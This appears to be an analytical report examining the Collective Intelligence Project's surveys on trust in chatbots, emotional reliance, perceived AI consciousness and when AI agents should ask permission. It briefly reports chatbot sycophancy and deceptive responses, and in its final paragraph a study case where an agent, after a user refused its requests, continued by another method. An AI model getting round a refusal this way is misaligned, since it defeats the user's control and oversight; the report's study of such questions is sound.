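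Ipsos also asked whether people trust other people not to discriminate, which allows a fairer comparison than the one between chatbots and politicians. In 2024, 54% trusted AI and 45% trusted people. In 2025, the figure was 55% for both, so AI no longer had an advantage, though a ten-point rise in trust in people in one year is large enough to treat with some suspicion.

When a question is about accuracy, trust tends to be much lower than in CIP's figures, at least in the United States. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports on a Quinnipiac University telephone poll of 1,397 randomly selected adults, in which only 21% trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time and 76% trusted it only sometimes or hardly ever. The results of a survey of 1,501 American adults by the firm Proof Strategies are closer to CIP's. Government Technology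 reports that 37% trusted AI searches to provide reliable information and 31% trusted information from the US government. Proof Strategies asked about each source separately, as CIP did, but AI led by only 6 points.

More than half of people worldwide are unwilling to trust AI, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). CIP found more trust in chatbots, which may also be partly because the members of its online panel use AI more than most people do.

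### The gap between chatbots and the companies that make them

In every version of CIP's figures, trust in chatbots is 21 to 23 percentage points higher than trust in AI companies, so at least a fifth of respondents must trust chatbots but not AI companies.

Opinion on AI companies is divided, with 34.6% of respondents trusting them and 36.9% distrusting them. With about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on the difference is about 5 points, so the 2.3-point gap could be due to chance. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) therefore overstates the distrust when it writes that people "trust the tools while distrusting the companies that build them" and, in its article on emotional support, that they "deeply distrust" these companies. In GD8, AI companies scored higher on trust than governments and big technology companies, although CIP had earlier reported that they scored lower than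 traditional corporations.

Some of the gap probably comes from the wording of the questions. People judge chatbots by what they do for the user and companies by whether they do what is right, which is a harder standard to meet. CIP's posts also often say "their" chatbot, and if the questionnaire did the same, respondents would have thought of a tool they had chosen and found useful. An AI company is more likely to remind them of news stories about lawsuits, lost jobs and billionaires.

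Ipsos used different wording and found a gap of only 7 points between trust in AI not to discriminate and trust in companies to protect personal data. That comparison is also uneven, because the questions concern different risks and the second covers every company that uses AI, including banks and shops.

Wording is unlikely to explain everything, because AI companies also do badly when the question mentions interests. The Decoder reports that in the Quinnipiac poll, 5% of Americans thought organisations representing their interests were leading the development of AI, and 47% thought they were not. Johnson (2026), in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, writes that a majority of US voters lack confidence in AI executives to put society's interests first. Both results are limited to the United States, and the second concerns society's interests rather than the voters'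 own.

CIP could measure the effect of wording by randomly dividing the respondents in one round into two groups. It could ask one group whether chatbots and AI companies act in the respondent's best interests, and the other whether both do what is right. Any gap between trust in chatbots and trust in AI companies that remained within each group would be due to something other than the mismatch in wording.

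CIP's researchers told Project Liberty that people also trust their cars more than carmakers, so even a real gap might be unremarkable. But the researchers see chatbots as different because they keep changing after people have begun to use them. A company can retrain a chatbot to be more flattering or to keep people talking for longer, and users will rarely know. Someone who trusts a chatbot but not its maker is therefore relying on the future decisions of a company they don't trust, which is a good reason to take the gap seriously, whatever its exact size.

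### Why chatbots rank so high

In its article on emotional support, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) suggests that trust is moving from democratic institutions to algorithms. It says this may be "one of the most significant institutional trust transfers in recent history", but that it is too early to tell.

A transfer of trust from institutions to chatbots would require trust in institutions to fall while trust in chatbots rose, ideally among the same people. A ranking from a single year can't show that. Distrust of government is also much older than chatbots. CleanTechnica points out that it has been widespread in the United States for decades, and cites a Pew finding that 17% of Americans trust the government to do what is right. Public research institutions rank near the top, which would be unlikely if people were turning away from institutions in general.

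The raw data can partly test whether people are shifting their trust from institutions to chatbots. If they are, respondents who distrust their representatives should trust chatbots more than other respondents do. A shift is less plausible if the same people tend to trust both. Even a clear negative relationship would not show whether the distrust of representatives or the trust in chatbots came first.

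In its post on GD6, the Collective Intelligence Project suggests that people are "responding to where they experience consistent responsiveness and reliability", and not necessarily giving machines moral authority. Respondents' own reasons partly fit this explanation. According to Project Liberty, some described chatbots as present and attentive in ways that institutions often are not, while others said that a chatbot has no agenda, no ambition and no obvious reason to mislead them. CleanTechnica quotes Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, as saying that chatbots can seem neutral even when they express a contestable view.

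Good service can't fully explain this trust in chatbots. Social media platforms are also available at any hour and respond instantly, yet they are among the least trusted organisations on the list. Research institutions rank high although most people never deal with one. Respondents' belief that chatbots have no agenda may explain more, since many people think politicians and social media companies want something from them. If so, their trust depends on a belief that commercial pressure could easily make false.

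A third possibility is that the ranking compares things that people trust in different senses. Project Liberty calls the comparison between chatbots and elected officials "apples-to-oranges", because chatbots act as personal companions and officials mostly do not. (The same newsletter goes on to conclude that trust is flowing away from institutions, which is hard to reconcile with this objection.)

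*AI and Trust* (Schneier, 2023) distinguishes trust in a person from trust in a service. Someone who needs a package delivered can ask a friend or pay the post office. They trust the friend because of the friend's morals and reputation. They trust the post office to be reliable and predictable, which laws and technology make possible. Schneier was not writing about CIP, but his distinction suggests that a respondent who trusts a chatbot may mean only that it reliably does what they ask, while the same respondent may judge a politician's character.

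Chatbots and elected representatives also do different jobs. A chatbot deals with one user at a time and seldom has to refuse one person something to give it to another. Representatives constantly have to make such trade-offs when they raise taxes, close a hospital or decide where to build a road. Many voters will think a representative has failed to act in their best interests even when the decision was fair.

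This objection seems the strongest of the three readings, at least for politicians. It is weaker for family doctors, who also deal with people one at a time and whom respondents trust more than chatbots. The comparison between chatbots and faith and community leaders is also fairly sound, since many of these leaders give personal advice and CIP used the same wording for both. Chatbots' 12-point lead over these leaders is therefore better evidence of unusual trust in chatbots than their 30-point lead over politicians.

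### Certainty after using AI

Trust in chatbots matters more if they affect what people believe. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that 44.5% of respondents felt more certain about their beliefs after interacting with AI and 4.8% felt less certain. It says AI was a third as likely as social media to cause doubt, which implies that about 14% felt less certain after using social media. It concludes from this comparison that AI reinforces beliefs "more powerfully than social media".

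The comparison is incomplete because the summary omits how many people felt more certain after using social media. If that figure were also around 45%, AI and social media would be about equally likely to strengthen beliefs, and the only difference would be that social media is more likely to weaken them.

Greater certainty isn't always bad, either. Someone who correctly believes that a medicine is unsafe to take with alcohol should become more certain when a chatbot confirms it, and someone who believes it is safe should become less certain when corrected. The question doesn't distinguish between people whose beliefs deserved confirmation and people whom a chatbot simply flattered. It also relies on people noticing and remembering how their certainty changed.

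CIP worries that chatbots are too agreeable. It argues that by consistently agreeing with users, they can reinforce false beliefs without giving false information. Aaronson and Moreno (2026) write that researchers have found this tendency, known as sycophancy, in nearly every chatbot, along with inaccuracy and deceptive responses. But according to Project Liberty, 77% of users think AI should challenge inaccurate statements. CIP's researchers see this as a wish to be corrected on facts and reassured about feelings.

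Experiments show that conversations with AI can also make beliefs more accurate. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), researchers randomly assigned people to investigate political topics with a chatbot (Claude, GPT-4 or Mistral) or through an internet search. Each person investigated two of four topics (criminal justice, COVID-19, immigration and climate change), with the other two as a comparison, and rated their belief in misinformation before and after. The chatbots increased knowledge as effectively as the search did.

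*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* tested whether talking to an AI could weaken beliefs that people might be expected to defend. Some participants discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. The conversations about conspiracy theories lowered belief in them. The corrected data cover 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second.

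These results are evidence against the idea that AI inevitably reinforces people's existing views. They don't refute CIP's concern about everyday use, because the researchers chose the task in both experiments. Someone who asks a chatbot to help investigate immigration policy wants information, while someone who describes a quarrel with a friend may want support. To test the role of agreeableness itself, researchers would have to give people chatbots that differ only in how readily they agree, and measure people's certainty and accuracy before and after the conversations.

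CIP also reports that one in seven respondents have a friend who has had "reality-distorting experiences" from using AI. The share of users who have had them could be much lower. If each respondent knew 20 people well enough to notice, a rate below 1% among those people would produce that result.

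## Emotional support, companionship and romance with AI

More than four in ten respondents to the Global Dialogues use AI for emotional support at least once a week, and about one in ten would consider a romantic relationship with an AI. In *How the World Lives with AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) lists such results close together and writes that many people are "beginning to outsource emotional regulation and social connection to AI". The results come from five separate questions, about what people do, expect to do, accept in others and would consider for themselves, so they don't measure a single trend.

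| What respondents answered | Result |
|---|---|
| How often they use AI for emotional support or personal issues | 15% daily, 43% at least weekly, 67% at least monthly |
| Whether they would come to rely on AI emotional support | about one in five (27.6% in another version) |
| Whether AI companions are acceptable for lonely people | 54% yes |
| Whether a romantic relationship with an AI is acceptable | 17% yes |
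| Whether they would consider one themselves if AI became advanced enough | 11% yes |

### What counts as emotional support

The usage figures overlap because people who use AI for emotional support daily also count as weekly and monthly users. When each person is counted only once, 15% use it daily, 28% weekly, 24% monthly and 33% less often or never. The daily and weekly figures match those that *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* gives for GD4, the round on human–AI relationships.

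The Collective Intelligence Project reports in its article on emotional support that 42.8% of respondents turn to AI at least weekly for "emotional support or personal issues". If the questionnaire used the same phrase, the question also covered ordinary personal advice, such as how to ask a flatmate about unpaid rent. Someone who wanted only that kind of advice could truthfully answer yes without having looked for comfort.

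People often ask chatbots for advice in difficult moments. *If Eleanor Rigby Had Met ChatGPT*, by de Wynter, found that users sought advice or validation in 37% of the ChatGPT conversations classified as lonely. People who say they use AI for emotional support often mean something practical. *Use of AI for emotional support* (2026), a cross-cultural study, let these users choose several purposes from a list. Stress and anxiety was chosen by 49.4%, finding information, such as where to get support, by 38.6%, and relationship conflicts by 30.2%.

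The share of respondents who turn to AI for comfort every week is therefore probably lower than 43%, but the size of the difference is unknown because the question combined comfort with advice. A British survey listed these activities separately. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI*, people in that survey turned to chatbots for personal advice, emotional support and meaningful conversation, and 38% said they trusted chatbots for advice on personal relationships.

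The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) also uses the word "companion" loosely. It reports on its Index page that 54.5% of parents and 42.2% of non-parents "use AI companions", but doesn't explain what counted as a companion. The figure for all respondents must lie between those two, so it can't be the 67% who use AI for emotional support monthly. It could be the 42.8% who use AI for emotional support weekly only if about 5% of respondents were parents, which is very unlikely. The companion figures must therefore come from another question or another round.

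CIP's article says that AI went from a tool for tasks to "emotional infrastructure" in less than a year. Its figures show that emotional use is common among respondents, but the article gives no earlier figure to show that this use grew quickly.

### Expecting to rely on it

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) has described the question about reliance in three ways. Its article on emotional support says that more than one in five people would probably come to rely regularly on AI support if it made them feel better. Its Index page says that one in five would rely on it even knowing that it isn't "genuine". *People are starting to believe that AI is conscious* also mentions the lack of genuineness, but gives the share as 27.6% and calls it "nearly a third", though it is closer to a quarter.

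With about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on 27.6% is less than 3 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of six or seven points. CIP may have asked two different questions, or it may have counted only the firmest answers for one figure and included milder ones for the other.

Whichever figure is right, the question is hypothetical, and its premise that the support works makes a yes more likely. Even so, most respondents did not say they would rely on it. If 42.8% use AI for support or personal issues every week and at most 27.6% expect to rely on it, at least 15% use it weekly without expecting to rely on it. This suggests that many people don't regard frequent use as reliance. Some of this group may use AI only for advice. Others may underestimate how attached they are, since people rarely plan to become dependent on something.

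### Accepting it for others and considering it oneself

Approval falls sharply as the relationship becomes more intimate. While 54% find AI companions acceptable for lonely people, only 17% find romance with an AI acceptable, and 11% would consider it themselves.

The survey question was about companions for lonely people, so respondents probably compared a companion with having nobody to talk to, rather than with spending time with friends. The 54% figure doesn't show how many respondents would approve of a companion for someone with a full social life, or would want one themselves.

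The 11% figure also comes with a condition that the Index page leaves out. Agnew writes that these respondents would consider a romance "should AI become advanced enough". Some may have pictured a future machine with feelings of its own, so the figure shows little about interest in today's chatbots.

Acceptance can also coexist with considerable scepticism. CIP reports that 54.1% of respondents resist fully anthropomorphising AI, or treating it as if it were human. If the same people answered both questions, at least 8% must resist seeing AI as human and still accept it as company for the lonely. The true overlap is probably much larger, because the two views don't conflict. A woman can be glad that her widowed uncle talks to a chatbot in the evenings and be sure that it has no feelings for him. *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* describes the same combination among users in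 GD4, most of whom don't believe that AI genuinely cares but turn to it anyway.

People can also like something for themselves and worry about its effect on everyone. The best evidence comes from a report outside the Global Dialogues, Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026). It found that 77% of Americans who use chatbots for personal or social purposes often or sometimes feel better after interacting with AI, yet a majority of these users predict that AI will increase isolation and loneliness. More than a quarter of them must therefore hold both views. Similarly, a population that mostly accepts AI companions for lonely people may be uneasy about intimacy with AI in general.

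### How definitions change the numbers

The polling company YouGov carried out the Elon survey in May 2026. It interviewed 4,268 American adults who use the internet, and matched and weighted the sample to resemble the population. The report calls 27% of them "AI companion users", meaning they had used a chatbot for at least one of seven purposes in the past six months. The first column below shows what percentage of the 1,000 companion users chose each purpose. The second multiplies that percentage by 27% to estimate the figure for all American adults online.

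| Purpose | Share of companion users | Share of US adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 66% | 18% |
| Advice on personal matters | 38% | 10% |
| Discussing feelings or things on their mind | 32% | 9% |
| Sharing thoughts and experiences | 29% | 8% |
| Company when lonely | 20% | 5% |
| Role-playing situations they might face | 17% | 5% |
| Romantic chat | 9% | 2% |
| Any of these | 100% | 27% |

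Someone who asked a chatbot for a few jokes in March counts as a companion user under this definition. If it included only people who sought company when lonely, the figure would be 5% instead of 27%.

Elon's definition is broader than CIP's, because it includes entertainment and covers six months rather than one, so it should produce a higher figure. Yet CIP's monthly figure of 67% is about two and a half times Elon's. National differences might explain some of the gap. The question format might too, since respondents may recall less when they tick items on a list than when they answer one broad question. But much of the gap probably comes from CIP's reliance on an online panel whose members use AI unusually often.

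Wording had a large effect even among the same 1,000 people in the Elon survey. Only 32% of companion users ticked "discussing my feelings or things on my mind" as a purpose, but 50% agreed that they use AI to "talk through personal problems or feelings". 20% said they had used it for company when lonely, while 38% agreed that they "sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone". The second version in each pair is slightly broader, and people tend to agree with survey statements.

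In another survey, YouGov polled 9,912 people in the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, Indonesia and Hong Kong for the Tokyo media company Star X Gen. According to the news agency AFP's June 2026 report, *Survey finds generational split over AI companions*, 17% would consider using advanced AI-powered companion devices and 59% would not. This 17% isn't comparable to CIP's 17%, which is about whether romance with an AI is acceptable. "Companion device" also suggests a gadget or a robot, and someone who discusses a divorce with ChatGPT on a phone might not want one.

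Answers were more favourable when YouGov asked about people in general. Among those aged 18 to 24, 48% thought AI companions could make people happier through emotional support over the next decade, compared with about a quarter of those aged 55 and over. Only 32% of the younger group thought companions could deepen personal connections and improve overall wellbeing. As in the Global Dialogues, approval depended on whether the question was about emotional support or close relationships, and on whose life would be affected.

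Stanford HAI defines AI companionship more narrowly, as a relationship with a system designed for ongoing emotional and social support. Its *AI Index Report 2026* cites experts who expect 10% of American adults to use AI for companionship every day by 2027, and 15% by 2030. CIP found that 15% of its respondents used AI for emotional support daily in 2025, but that figure isn't equivalent to the 2030 forecast, which uses a narrower measure and covers only the United States. The Stanford report also includes an Ipsos survey for Google in which 52% of people across 21 countries felt at least somewhat excited about using AI for companionship. That is close to CIP's 54%, but excitement is a stronger reaction than finding something acceptable for lonely people.

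### Do one in three people think AI might be conscious?

CIP asked whether respondents had ever felt that an AI "truly understood" their emotions or "seemed conscious", and 36.3% said yes. Either experience is enough for a yes, so someone who felt understood by a chatbot's reply about a break-up should say yes even if they find the idea of a conscious machine absurd. The share who felt that an AI seemed conscious could therefore be anything up to 36.3%.

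Feeling understood could account for much of the total. In Elon University's survey, 43% of companion users agreed that AI understands them as a person, and 39% that it understands them better than most people do. The explanations Agnew quotes from CIP's respondents are consistent with this. One person mentioned the AI's "selecting what tasks I need", and 38 participants agreed. Another praised its suggestions for resolving a situation, and 34 agreed. None of the five answers she quotes mentions consciousness.

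The word "seemed" also matters, because a chatbot can seem conscious for a moment to someone who is certain that it isn't, just as a stick half under water can seem bent to someone who knows it is straight. According to *AI and Consciousness* (2026), systems with very human characteristics can trigger the feeling that there is *someone* in there. The question also covers any time in the past, so the result includes people who had the feeling once and later dismissed it.

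CIP's summaries report this experience as a belief. *How the World Lives with AI* says that one in three people "believe that their AI might be conscious", and CIP's article on emotional support says that one in three "believe their AI showed consciousness at some point". Neither statement follows from the question. CIP's Index page repeats most of the text of *How the World Lives with AI* but not its claim about consciousness.

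A different result comes closer to supporting that claim. *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that three in ten GD4 respondents had at some point thought their chatbot might be self-aware. If CIP asked this as a separate question, the result shows that the thought has occurred to these respondents, but not that they still believe it. If it is only a paraphrase of the question about feeling understood, it provides no additional evidence.

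Surveys of Americans show how much answers about AI consciousness depend on the wording of the question. In the comparison of Prolific and Ipsos samples, fewer than one in five people in either group believed that sentient AI already exists. But the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* reports that most people in a survey of 300 Americans said ChatGPT *could have the capacity* for consciousness. Those who used ChatGPT more were more likely to attribute consciousness to it. If the same is true in other countries, a panel with many frequent users will say yes to such questions more often than the general population would.

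Some surveys separate these ideas better. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) asked people directly whether any existing AI is sentient and let them answer "not sure". CIP's results include no "not sure" answers, since the yes and no answers add up to 100%. The 2024 paper also used sliding scales for particular mental abilities. In 2023, respondents gave AI an average of 67.1 for thinking analytically but only 36.8 for experiencing emotions. Both scores had risen since 2021, which suggests that people were attributing more mental ability to AI but still distinguished clearly between reasoning and feeling.

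People also mean different things by consciousness, so *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) first asked respondents what consciousness, sentience or agency requires. For consciousness, the options included perception and awareness, emotions, self-awareness and intelligence. Two respondents could agree about what a chatbot can do but disagree about whether it is conscious, because one thinks consciousness requires only perception and intelligence and the other thinks it requires emotions.

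### What people say would convince them

CIP also asked which behaviours would be somewhat or very convincing signs that an AI was conscious. Agnew gives these results for 1,024 respondents:

| Behaviour | Convincing |
|---|---|
| Asking spontaneous questions that suggest genuine curiosity | 58.3% |
| Showing significant learning and adaptation over time | 54.3% |
| Discussing its own goals, motivations or intentions | 49.5% |
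| Making statements of empathy | 36.5% |

Agnew twice writes that learning and adaptation scored highest, but her figures put spontaneous questions four points ahead. That gap is close to the margin of error, so the order of the top two is uncertain. In its post on consciousness, CIP wrongly gives the 58.3% as the figure for "adaptive behaviors". The low score for empathy is much more certain, since it is 13 points below the next behaviour on the list.

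Agnew concludes that people judge consciousness by sophisticated behaviour rather than by what an AI says about emotions, and that they look for behaviour nobody programmed. The first claim fits the results only loosely, because half the respondents found it convincing when an AI talked about its own goals, which is also something it says. The second claim is harder to support, because users can't tell whether a question is spontaneous. A company can train a chatbot to end its replies with a curious question just to keep the conversation going.

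The open answers also show that what people expect to convince them can differ from what impresses them. When respondents described the moment an AI had seemed conscious or understanding, one wrote "When he says he understands human feelings", and 39 participants agreed, even though statements of empathy were the least convincing behaviour in the poll. The Collective Intelligence Project warns that users' stated preferences don't reliably predict when they will attribute consciousness to AI.

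The same post claims that people who believe AI is conscious cite their own experiences, and it quotes two examples. One is a respondent's remark about an AI slowly changing its tone. The other, "spontaneous, unprompted questions suggesting genuine curiosity", matches the poll option word for word, so it is probably CIP's wording rather than a respondent's.

Showing people real examples would be a better way to find out what impresses them than asking them to predict their own reactions. In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025), researchers gave 123 South Koreans a short explanation of subjective consciousness and asked them to rate 99 passages for it on a five-point scale. They also analysed features of the passages, such as how much emotion the AI expressed, to see which went with high ratings. CIP could show respondents two versions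 of the same reply, with and without an empathetic sentence, and compare their answers.

CIP points out that even people who are reluctant to call AI conscious form emotional relationships with it. Believing that an AI is conscious may therefore matter less for emotional attachment than the debate suggests. That belief varies unusually widely between regions, but the regional differences may not reliably predict who becomes attached.

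### CIP's warning about dependence

In its article on emotional support, the Collective Intelligence Project calls AI "a new form of soft power". It argues that whoever controls the systems people turn to for comfort influences those people's wellbeing and decisions, and that this influence builds up over many conversations. Regulators who check individual replies for false or harmful content could miss it. For example, a chatbot could encourage someone a little more each week to stay in and talk without ever producing a reply that broke a rule.

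Agnew adds that people depend on these systems even though they lack the durability expected of critical infrastructure. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, describes members' grief after model updates changed their companions. Some members had bought wedding rings. Most had not set out to find a partner, and their relationships had developed while they were using AI for something practical.

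That last finding makes it hard to limit the problem to specialised companion apps. Among Elon's companion users, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. Brookings' *What happens when AI chatbots replace real human connection* reports that Character.AI's users averaged 93 minutes a day on the app in 2024.

In the Elon survey, 31% of companion users consider their AI a friend, and 24% would miss it a lot if they could no longer discuss personal matters with it. These groups make up about 8% and 6% of all American adults online. Some companion users also notice behaviour of the kind that worries CIP. 35% say the AI at times agrees with them too much, and 27% say it at times tries to keep them talking. Only 6% say it at times discourages them from talking to other people. One in five have asked an AI whether they were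 using AI in a healthy way or becoming dependent on it.

These figures only count people who noticed the problem themselves, so they may miss those it affects most. But they give little evidence that chatbots have replaced human company for most users. When asked whom they would rather talk to, 59% chose friends and family, 11% chose AI, and 27% valued both about equally.

### The evidence on loneliness

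The case for AI companions starts with how common loneliness is. The Khazanah Research Institute's *AI Companionship I* reports, citing the World Health Organization, that loneliness significantly affects the wellbeing of one in six people. According to Brookings, the share of Americans with no close friends rose from 3% in 1990 to 12% by 2021. Chatbots can't have caused that rise, because ChatGPT didn't appear until late 2022.

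A chatbot may also be the only support available to someone who is awake with worry at three in the morning and can't afford a therapist. When users in the cross-cultural study rated the benefits of chatbots out of 5, they gave round-the-clock availability 4.26, low cost compared with therapy 4.12, and the chance to express feelings without fear of judgement 4.09.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the support works, at least briefly. Stanford HAI's review cites research in which AI companions reduced loneliness about as much as interacting with another person. It also reports that 11.9% of users valued constant availability and 6.2% reported better mental health. These percentages come from *My Boyfriend is AI*, which analysed popular posts in one enthusiastic community, so they shouldn't be applied to users in general. People who tried a companion and gave up are unlikely to post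 there.

The effects over longer periods are less clear. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, ran a four-week randomised trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. They varied whether people typed, talked to a neutral voice or talked to an engaging voice, and whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, an article that covers both this trial and a related analysis of everyday ChatGPT use, concludes that the chatbot may ease loneliness but increase dependence.

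Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial can show whether voice has different effects from text, but not whether using ChatGPT is better than not using it. If participants became less lonely over the four weeks, the routine of a daily task or the passage of time could also have been the cause.

Chatbots may also help only some lonely people. *If Eleanor Rigby Had Met ChatGPT* found that 40% of the lonely conversations that turned toxic were confrontational. These exchanges averaged three turns longer than other conversations, and one lasted 67 turns. The chatbot avoided escalating conflict, but de Wynter suspects that it relieves loneliness only when the user is receptive. He could not conclude that people seeking companionship benefited, and he found signs of serious risks, including worse isolation. The paper first appeared in 2024, so later models may respond better.

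Choice may also matter. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which people discussed emotional experiences with an AI or a human stranger, for about a dozen exchanges on average. Participants then said how satisfied they were and whom they would prefer to talk to about a significant emotional experience in future. Support from AI was better only for people who had chosen it, but talking to an AI changed people's preferences even when they had not chosen to do so.

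The first result is encouraging for the people in CIP's usage figures, who presumably chose to talk to a chatbot. It applies less to services that send people to one because no human is available. The second result supports CIP's concern because it suggests that using AI for support can change whom people want to turn to next. However, the comparison was with a stranger, and AI may still be a poor substitute for a friend.

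A chatbot can also relieve someone's loneliness and make them dependent on it. Someone who reliably feels less lonely after talking to a chatbot has a good reason to keep doing it, and the habit may be harmless if they still see their friends. CIP's question about reliance can't distinguish that case from one in which the chatbot gradually replaces their friends. To tell the two apart, CIP would have to ask the same people about both their human contacts and their use of AI, then ask again months later. The Global Dialogues repeat some questions, but they recruit a new sample for each round.

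## When AI should ask before acting

The sixth round of the Global Dialogues (GD6) was about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as booking a flight, paying a bill or negotiating a price. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) announced the round in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, saying it wanted to learn how far people trust agents and what trade-offs they would accept between convenience, privacy, speed and oversight.

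An agent can leave control with its user by asking for permission and explaining what it wants to do before it acts. Afterwards, it can make the action easy to undo or hand the problem to a person. Permission prevents a mistake only if the user notices it in time, and a good explanation makes that more likely. Undoing an action helps even if nobody noticed the mistake beforehand, but it isn't always possible. For example, an agent can cancel a restaurant booking but often can't recover money sent to a fraudster. A person may solve a problem that the agent doesn't understand, but may take days to reply.

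The Collective Intelligence Project reports that people want AI to ask permission, explain its actions, and let them undo those actions or get help from a human. Its post on GD6 gives percentages only for permission and human help.

### What respondents said

The post paraphrases the survey questions, so the descriptions in this table are CIP's and may differ from what respondents read.

| Subject of the question | Result | Base |
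|---|---|---|
| How AI should behave in high-stakes settings, such as handling money, suggesting medical actions or organising family logistics | about 80% prefer systems that ask before acting, even if they are slower | all respondents |
| Whether a person should step in when AI makes an error | 94% want this | people who use AI daily for work |
| Automatic refunds for financial mistakes caused by AI | about 75% call them very important | unclear |
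| Rules for AI | nearly half want stricter rules than for ordinary apps | all respondents |
| Who is mainly accountable | most say the builders, rather than users or regulators | apparently all respondents |

The Collective Intelligence Project calls the wish for human backup "nearly universal", but the 94% covers only people who use AI daily for work. The project also reports that 53% of respondents aged 18 to 35 and 42% of older ones use AI daily for work or personal tasks. Daily work users therefore make up at most 53% of GD6's 1,037 respondents, or about 550 people, and 94% of that group is at most half of the sample. People who use AI less may want human help just as much, but this figure doesn't measure that. The refund figure appears in the same sentence as the 94%, so it may also describe only daily work users.

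The permission result is more informative than the results on refunds and human backup because the permission question mentioned a drawback, which is that a system that asks first is slower. About one in five respondents did not choose the system that asks. The refund question mentioned no drawback, so hardly anyone had a reason to oppose refunds. If CIP had added that refunds would make the service more expensive, or that companies would respond by limiting what agents can do, fewer people might have called refunds very important.

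Even the permission question included only one drawback of asking, which is that it slows the agent down. Asking also interrupts the user, who has to read the request and think about it. CIP acknowledges in its announcement of the round that oversight takes effort. Someone who would happily wait an hour for an agent to finish a task might still object to answering 20 questions during that hour.

Most respondents were also answering hypothetically. CIP found that delegating financial tasks to AI was "nearly nonexistent", so few of them can have experienced an agent asking before every payment.

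The answers about rules suggest that many people see asking permission as a matter of product design. If 80% want agents to ask before acting and fewer than 50% want stricter rules for them than for ordinary apps, at least 30% want agents to ask but don't call for stricter rules. Some of these people may expect companies to build agents this way without a new law. Others may think that existing rules for banks and doctors are enough.

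Holding builders accountable fits the low trust in AI companies that CIP found in other questions. People who doubt that a company will do the right thing voluntarily have more reason to want it held accountable for its mistakes. But "builders" is ambiguous when one company trains the model, another turns it into a shopping assistant and a third processes the payment.

### An agent pays a bill

Suppose a woman lets an agent handle her household bills. Her electricity usually costs €80 a month, but the new bill is for €310 and due tonight. An agent that followed the majority's preferences would tell her the amount, point out that it is nearly four times as much as usual, and ask whether to pay. If she approved and the bill turned out to be wrong, she would expect help from a person, an automatic refund, and a company that accepted responsibility.

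GD6 leaves open whether the agent should also ask about the usual €80. Many people already pay such bills by direct debit, without approving each payment, and would find a monthly question annoying. They would start to want one at some amount between €80 and €310, depending on their income.

She might also give a standing permission, such as "pay this company up to €100 a month", which is consent in advance, without seeing each bill. A respondent who likes this arrangement could reasonably have chosen either answer in GD6, since the agent asks before the first payment but not before later ones.

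Waiting for an answer can also do harm. If the €310 bill falls due while she is on a plane, an agent that waits for her reply may cost her a late fee, and one that pays without asking may cost her €230. The survey question described slowness as a drawback in performance, which sounds less serious than a missed deadline.

Asking for permission can also weaken the user's claim to a refund, because once she has approved the payment, the AI's builder can argue that the mistake was hers. Respondents' wish to decide for themselves could therefore conflict with their wish for builders to be responsible, unless approval leaves the builder's liability unchanged. CIP could have tested this by asking who should pay after a user approves a harmful action.

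Software designers have a partial answer to when AI should ask. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an "approval gate" that sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether the user can reverse them. The system blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. For the electricity bill, it could pay €80 to a familiar account, ask the user before paying the €310, and refuse to pay if someone had just changed the account number in an unsigned email.

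Someone still has to decide which actions need approval. The same paper warns that classifying actions too coarsely will block safe ones, while classifying them too finely makes the system burdensome to maintain. GD6 supports requiring approval for actions involving money and medicine, but it doesn't give designers a threshold for when to require it.

### What people do when agents keep asking

Programmers have more experience with agents than most people, because they use coding agents that can edit files and run commands on their computers. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code asks its user to approve each action. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, a newsletter article about Anthropic's research on millions of interactions, reports that users approve 93% of these requests. It also reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve everything automatically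 about 20% of the time, while those with about 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users approve requests without reading them, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the survey finding that people want to be asked. If 93% of an agent's requests are sensible, a careful user will approve 93% of them. To find out whether people read requests, researchers could insert a few harmful ones and count how many are approved.

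The rise in automatic approval also has several possible explanations. Anthropic describes it as a gradual build-up of trust. Its text, reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that some users may be changing a default setting that never suited them. People who dislike working with the agent are also less likely to reach 750 sessions, so the experienced group contains more people who trusted it from the start.

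Experienced users still supervise the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they interrupt it more often than newer users do, especially when something seems unusual. Instead of approving each step, they watch and step in. CIP's summary doesn't mention this option, which might appeal to people who want control but dislike being asked. It suits a programmer watching the screen, but is much less useful for a payment that takes a second and happens while the user is asleep.

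*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle approval requests from AI agents, concludes that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver work rather than growing trust. Refusing requests didn't always give participants control. One interviewee turned down several, but the agent continued by a different method, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still keeping to the limit.

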